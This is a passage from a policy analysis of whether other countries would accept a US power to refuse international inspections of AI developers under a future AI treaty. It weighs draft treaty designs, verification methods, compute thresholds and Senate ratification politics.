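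Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. A refusal power would therefore do the most damage in a treaty's early years, when inspectors would depend on visits. Inspectors could also interview staff and encourage whistleblowers, neither of which requires new equipment or entry to a data center. But an engineer with a security clearance could not lawfully answer questions about a classified project, so interviews would reveal the least about the sites where a President was most likely to refuse inspections.

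## Whether AI treaty partners would accept such a power

As of early December 2026, no treaty that sends international inspectors to AI developers is in force, so no government has had to decide whether another may refuse them entry. Any forecast is a judgment based on earlier treaties, governments' stated positions, and what each government would gain or lose. Other countries might accept a broad inspection veto if they had one too. They might accept only a narrow, agreed exclusion for military work, with other proof of compliance in place of access. Or they might reject any veto because it could keep inspectors out of the most important sites.

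### What governments say they want

The US government currently opposes the kind of treaty that would raise this question. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The same month, he brought together AI executives who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

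China sounds more willing. At a Security Council meeting the day after Trump's speech, it called for shared global governance while the United States rejected international controls, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes Beijing as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. China risks little by taking this position while Washington refuses to negotiate. It could also support oversight in general and still refuse to admit American inspectors to a company that works for the Chinese military.

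The two governments have agreed on smaller steps. In September they decided to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold AI talks in November, Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Inspectors could hardly check such a promise without seeing military command systems, which both countries guard more closely than any company's data center.

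Many other governments want some form of verification. In September, 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They asked companies to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess risks, and asked UN members to explore an international institution that could "enable verification". Neither the United States nor China is a signatory.

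At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that they start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the line between civilian and military technology was blurring (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He was warning about accountability, but a blurred line would also make an exemption for military work hard to define.

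The Paris Call of 9 November shows what some governments and developers are willing to sign today. The text, published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The developers promised to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text does not specify who decides what is appropriate, so a company could decline outside tests of a model it had adapted for the military without clearly breaking its word. The signatories also agreed to publish only the "non-sensitive findings" of evaluations. They gave nobody a right to inspect, so they do not need a veto over inspections. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French AI safety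 group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth.

At least one developer has asked for more verification. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed to the Security Council in September that states should have evaluation and verification systems for the most advanced AI (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

### What draft treaties say about military sites

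Researchers who propose AI treaties often borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) takes some principles from the convention. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites OPCW inspections as a precedent for visits to data centers and chip factories, and suggests stationing inspectors permanently at some sites. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) recommends considering challenge inspections as well, but warns that verification must balance transparency against national security.

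Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to strike that balance in a full treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is an American organization that wants to halt work on superintelligent AI. The treaty would ban the largest training runs and require monitoring of nearly all AI chips. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern it.

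The MIRI draft models its challenge inspections on the chemical treaty's but reverses the rule that an inspection goes ahead unless the Council stops it. No challenge inspection would take place unless both the United States and China approved. Either could block an inspection of its own territory without giving a reason, much as a President could under Section 307, although both would have agreed to this in the treaty. Other countries would have no such power. Once the Council approved an inspection, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

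At data centers a country has declared, monitoring would be continuous and would not require a Council vote. Sites sensitive for national security could have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreigners and stricter security during visits. The researchers expected that armed forces and intelligence agencies might want no monitoring at all, and offered these terms to make the agreement easier to accept. They conceded that different rules for different sites might look unfair and reduce support for the agreement.

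Under the MIRI draft, if the treaty's technical staff cannot get enough assurance about what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors or approved devices must confirm that they stay off. A military could keep its work secret but could not continue it on those chips. However, each Council member can veto decisions by the technical staff, so on a literal reading the United States or China could block an order to switch off its own chips.

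A government that used its veto this way would still take a serious risk. The draft permits members, as a last resort, to sabotage or attack facilities where they have credible evidence of forbidden AI development. A country that kept inspectors out would lose its best means of rebutting such evidence.

### If every country had a veto

Governments might accept an American veto over inspections because they want one for themselves. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, observes that states are reluctant to reveal the full scope of their military capabilities. That gives China as much reason to want a veto as the United States has. India's chemical weapons law shows that a government can respond to the American veto by writing its own.

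Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives some theoretical reason to think partners would accept a veto. He ranks preserving sovereignty above ease of verification when considering what conditions should allow countries to relax a limit on training. Although he is not discussing inspections, his reasoning applies to them too. Governments may change their minds about AI quickly, and one that feels trapped by an agreement is more likely to break it. A veto would give such a government a less drastic option than leaving the treaty.

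A treaty with a veto could also be better than none. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the arms control agreements of the early 1970s relied on monitoring from a distance because the Soviet Union objected to on-site inspections. Intrusive inspections came later. An AI treaty might likewise begin with lists of chips and visits to willing companies, and governments could narrow the veto as they gained confidence. The comparison is imperfect, because governments can count missile silos by satellite but cannot tell that way whether a data center is training a forbidden model.

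### How much a refusal would reveal

The main objection to a shared veto is that governments could no longer learn much from a refusal. Suppose 10% of the governments facing an inspection are cheating, and cheats refuse 90% of the time. Of 1,000 requests, 100 go to cheats, who refuse 90. The other 900 go to honest governments, some of which also refuse, to protect unrelated secrets.

Suppose inspectors make 1,000 requests, 100 of them to governments that are cheating. If cheating governments refuse 90% of the time and honest ones refuse 30% of the time, cheats account for 90 of the 360 refusals. A refusal therefore raises the chance that a government is cheating from 10% to 25%.

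| Honest governments refuse | Refusals by cheats | Refusals by honest governments | Chance of cheating after a refusal | Chance of cheating after admitting inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 90 | 45 | 67% | 1% |
| 30% of the time | 90 | 270 | 25% | 2% |
| 90% of the time | 90 | 810 | 10% | 10% |

The last column shows what others could infer from a government's decision to accept or refuse an inspection, before the inspectors had found anything. If honest governments seldom refuse, accepting an inspection is itself good evidence of compliance, but if they refuse as often as cheats do, the decision doesn't change anyone's estimate of whether a government is complying.

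A broad power would push honest governments towards the bottom row. Under a test as loose as Section 307's, an honest government could refuse almost any visit, and it would lose little if everyone regarded refusals as normal. It might even refuse visits to sites with nothing to hide, so that rivals could not use its refusals to identify its most secret sites. A government that was cheating could then refuse inspections without standing out.

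Under a narrow power, an honest government would have no legal ground to refuse an inspection at a site without classified work, so refusals there would be rare and alarming, as in the top row.

These percentages are illustrations, and 10% is probably too low a starting point for a challenge inspection, which another government requests because it already suspects something. If the chance of cheating starts at 40% and honest governments refuse 30% of the time, a refusal raises that chance to 67%. But if honest governments refuse as often as cheats, a refusal leaves it at 40%.

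If there is a 25% chance that a refusal hides cheating, other governments that treated every refusal as proof of cheating would be wrong three times out of four. Few would impose sanctions on those odds, but they could not safely ignore a refusal either.

### A narrow exclusion with other proof

Partners might therefore let a country close a few classified areas to inspectors if it offered other evidence about them. The US Additional Protocol is a poor model for this, because the United States owed the IAEA no inspections. An AI treaty that set the same limits for every member would be closer to the test-ban treaty, which has rules for restricted sites.

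Governments have long relied on inspection systems with gaps. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that IAEA inspectors do not have unconditional access to any location they choose, and describes nuclear safeguards as a mass of compromises that are still highly reliable in most cases. It also finds that safeguards treat states fairly consistently, which is a reason to make any exclusion from inspection available to every member rather than to one.

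The value of other proof of compliance depends on how hard it is to fake. Suppose that, after the refusal that raised the chance of cheating to 25%, an honest government could supply convincing evidence 90% of the time and a cheating one only 20% of the time. Supplying the evidence would lower the chance of cheating to 7%, below its level before the request, while failing to supply it would raise the chance to 73%. Section 307 does not require a President to supply such evidence, so without it other governments would still put the chance of cheating at 25%.

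The exclusion would also need boundaries that a government could not move after an accusation. Members could declare their closed areas when the treaty took effect, let inspectors count the chips inside, and agree not to add more without notice. If a government declared a hall secret only after someone asked to see it, others would reasonably suspect a cover-up.

The hardest part would be keeping commercial training out of the areas closed to inspectors. Partners would probably insist that the exclusion cover only military data and military versions of a model.

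### No veto at all

Some governments might refuse even this. A single hidden training run could defeat a treaty that limits the most powerful AI, and a country planning one would put it at a site inspectors could not enter. An exclusion for defense work could also protect the developers most able to break the limit.

Fear of the technology would strengthen this position. Finke argues that states accepted IAEA inspections, which they might otherwise have found too costly or too great a loss of sovereignty, because they considered nuclear war an unacceptable danger. He assumes that governments willing to negotiate limits on AI would take its risks about as seriously. That seems reasonable for a treaty that caps training, since a government with only mild concerns would have little reason to accept a cap. It is less convincing for a treaty that only requires safety tests.

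A treaty without a veto could still protect secrets through delay and managed access, as the chemical treaty does. For computers too secret to show even one foreign visitor, negotiators could adopt the MIRI draft's rule that chips nobody can check must stay off, without letting the owner veto the order to keep them off.

But armed forces would find that rule very hard to accept if they used those chips to run their daily operations. A government might sign the treaty, refuse to switch the chips off in a crisis, and dare the other parties to respond. Without a veto, its refusal would be a clear breach, which is useful, but that would not force it to comply.

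### Unequal effects of equal rules

Giving every country the same veto would satisfy some more than others. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of China's. Chinese inspectors at an American developer might therefore learn valuable methods, while American inspectors in China would probably learn less. The United States would then have more reason to use its veto, and China more reason to resent it.

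Most countries have no leading AI developer to protect, so a veto would be of little use to them, and it would give them less assurance about the countries that do have leading developers. Many of the 22 leaders who called for verification in September lead such countries without a leading developer. They might still accept a veto to bring the United States and China into a treaty, since an agreement without those two would leave out most advanced AI development. Other governments gave up on the biological weapons protocol in 2001 for a similar reason.

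### How many chips could stay hidden

The size of the closed area that partners could tolerate depends on the treaty's limit on training. The MIRI draft bans training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is less than some developers were already using in 2025. By its estimate, 16 Nvidia H100 chips would need two years to do that much training. The table extends this estimate to larger closed areas and to a limit 100 times higher, assuming that chips work together just as well in larger groups.

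| H100 chips in the closed area | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 73 days | 20 years |
| 1,600 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 16,000 | 18 hours | 73 days |

Even a modest military computer could exceed the stricter limit within weeks, so partners would have good reason to reject almost any exclusion. Under the looser limit, they could leave 1,600 chips uninspected for months at a time. Newer chips are faster than the H100, which would shorten all these times.

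Even under the looser limit, partners could hardly accept a veto that covered whole companies, since it would keep inspectors out of eight of the 20 training sites in the earlier example.

### Substitutes for a visit

A country could more easily justify keeping inspectors out if instruments could do their work. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain advanced AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. Researchers are working on several verification methods.

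*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters or leaves a data center. Equipment at the external connection converts the traffic into hashes (short codes that change if the data change) and timestamps each one. If inspectors later ask what the chips were doing, the owner must show that the declared work matches the stored codes. This could suit a sensitive site, because the codes do not reveal the data. A classified data center with no internet connection would need the equipment somewhere else, perhaps between the chips and their users.

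*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines the electric current that a chip draws. Its measurements come from an Nvidia H200, and a related set of recordings includes training hidden inside work that was supposed to be answering users' requests. A treaty's inspectors would have to catch this kind of deception. But experiments on a laboratory chip cannot show how well the method would work in a huge data center owned by a government trying to defeat it.

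Visits are the most practical method of verification for now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible today, although it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The paper also cites a judgment that the most demanding audits, which combine short-notice visits with destructive tests of chips and continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible. Partners asked to accept a veto in the next few years would therefore have few substitutes for the access they gave up. Their objections should weaken if other verification tools improve.

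### Could a treaty without a veto pass the Senate?

The United States might insist on a veto because its Senate did. Since 34 senators can defeat a treaty, a minority can demand changes.

Past votes suggest that a veto over inspections is not always necessary for Senate approval. In 1997, 74 senators approved the Chemical Weapons Convention although their resolution contained no power to refuse inspections on security grounds. In 2010 the Senate voted 71 to 26 for New START, which let Russian inspectors visit American nuclear bases. However, the margins were small, and the Chemical Weapons Convention would have failed if eight of its supporters had insisted on a veto. Russian inspectors also needed only to count and identify weapons, whereas AI inspectors might ask to see code and training records.

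An agreed exclusion would not guarantee approval either. The Senate rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, even though the treaty allowed members to restrict access to sensitive sites.

Senators can also influence a treaty before they vote on it. New START required the United States and Russia to share data from missile tests. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the chief American negotiator suggested that this requirement existed because senators mistakenly thought the data would help with verification. An inspection veto could enter an AI treaty in the same way, to reassure senators rather than to protect a secret that anyone had identified.

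A President could try to avoid the two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement, which does not need the Senate's consent. But the government would probably still need a law to make private AI companies admit foreign inspectors, and Congress could use that law to let the President refuse inspections, as it did with Section 307.

Foreign negotiators who knew this history would want protection against a repeat. They could require each country to submit its implementing law for review before it gained any rights under the treaty. They could also let members withhold equivalent access from a country that refused an inspection. The second rule would discourage a president from using a veto even if Congress enacted one later.

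A ban on reservations did not prevent Section 307, so negotiators would do better to write the exclusion into the treaty, where senators could see what it protected and other governments could limit it. For a treaty that capped training, the most likely compromise is a small number of declared military areas, with a limit on the chips in each and a duty to provide other evidence. Partners would have much less reason to accept a President's right to close any site, unless the treaty relied so little on inspections that a refusal hardly mattered.
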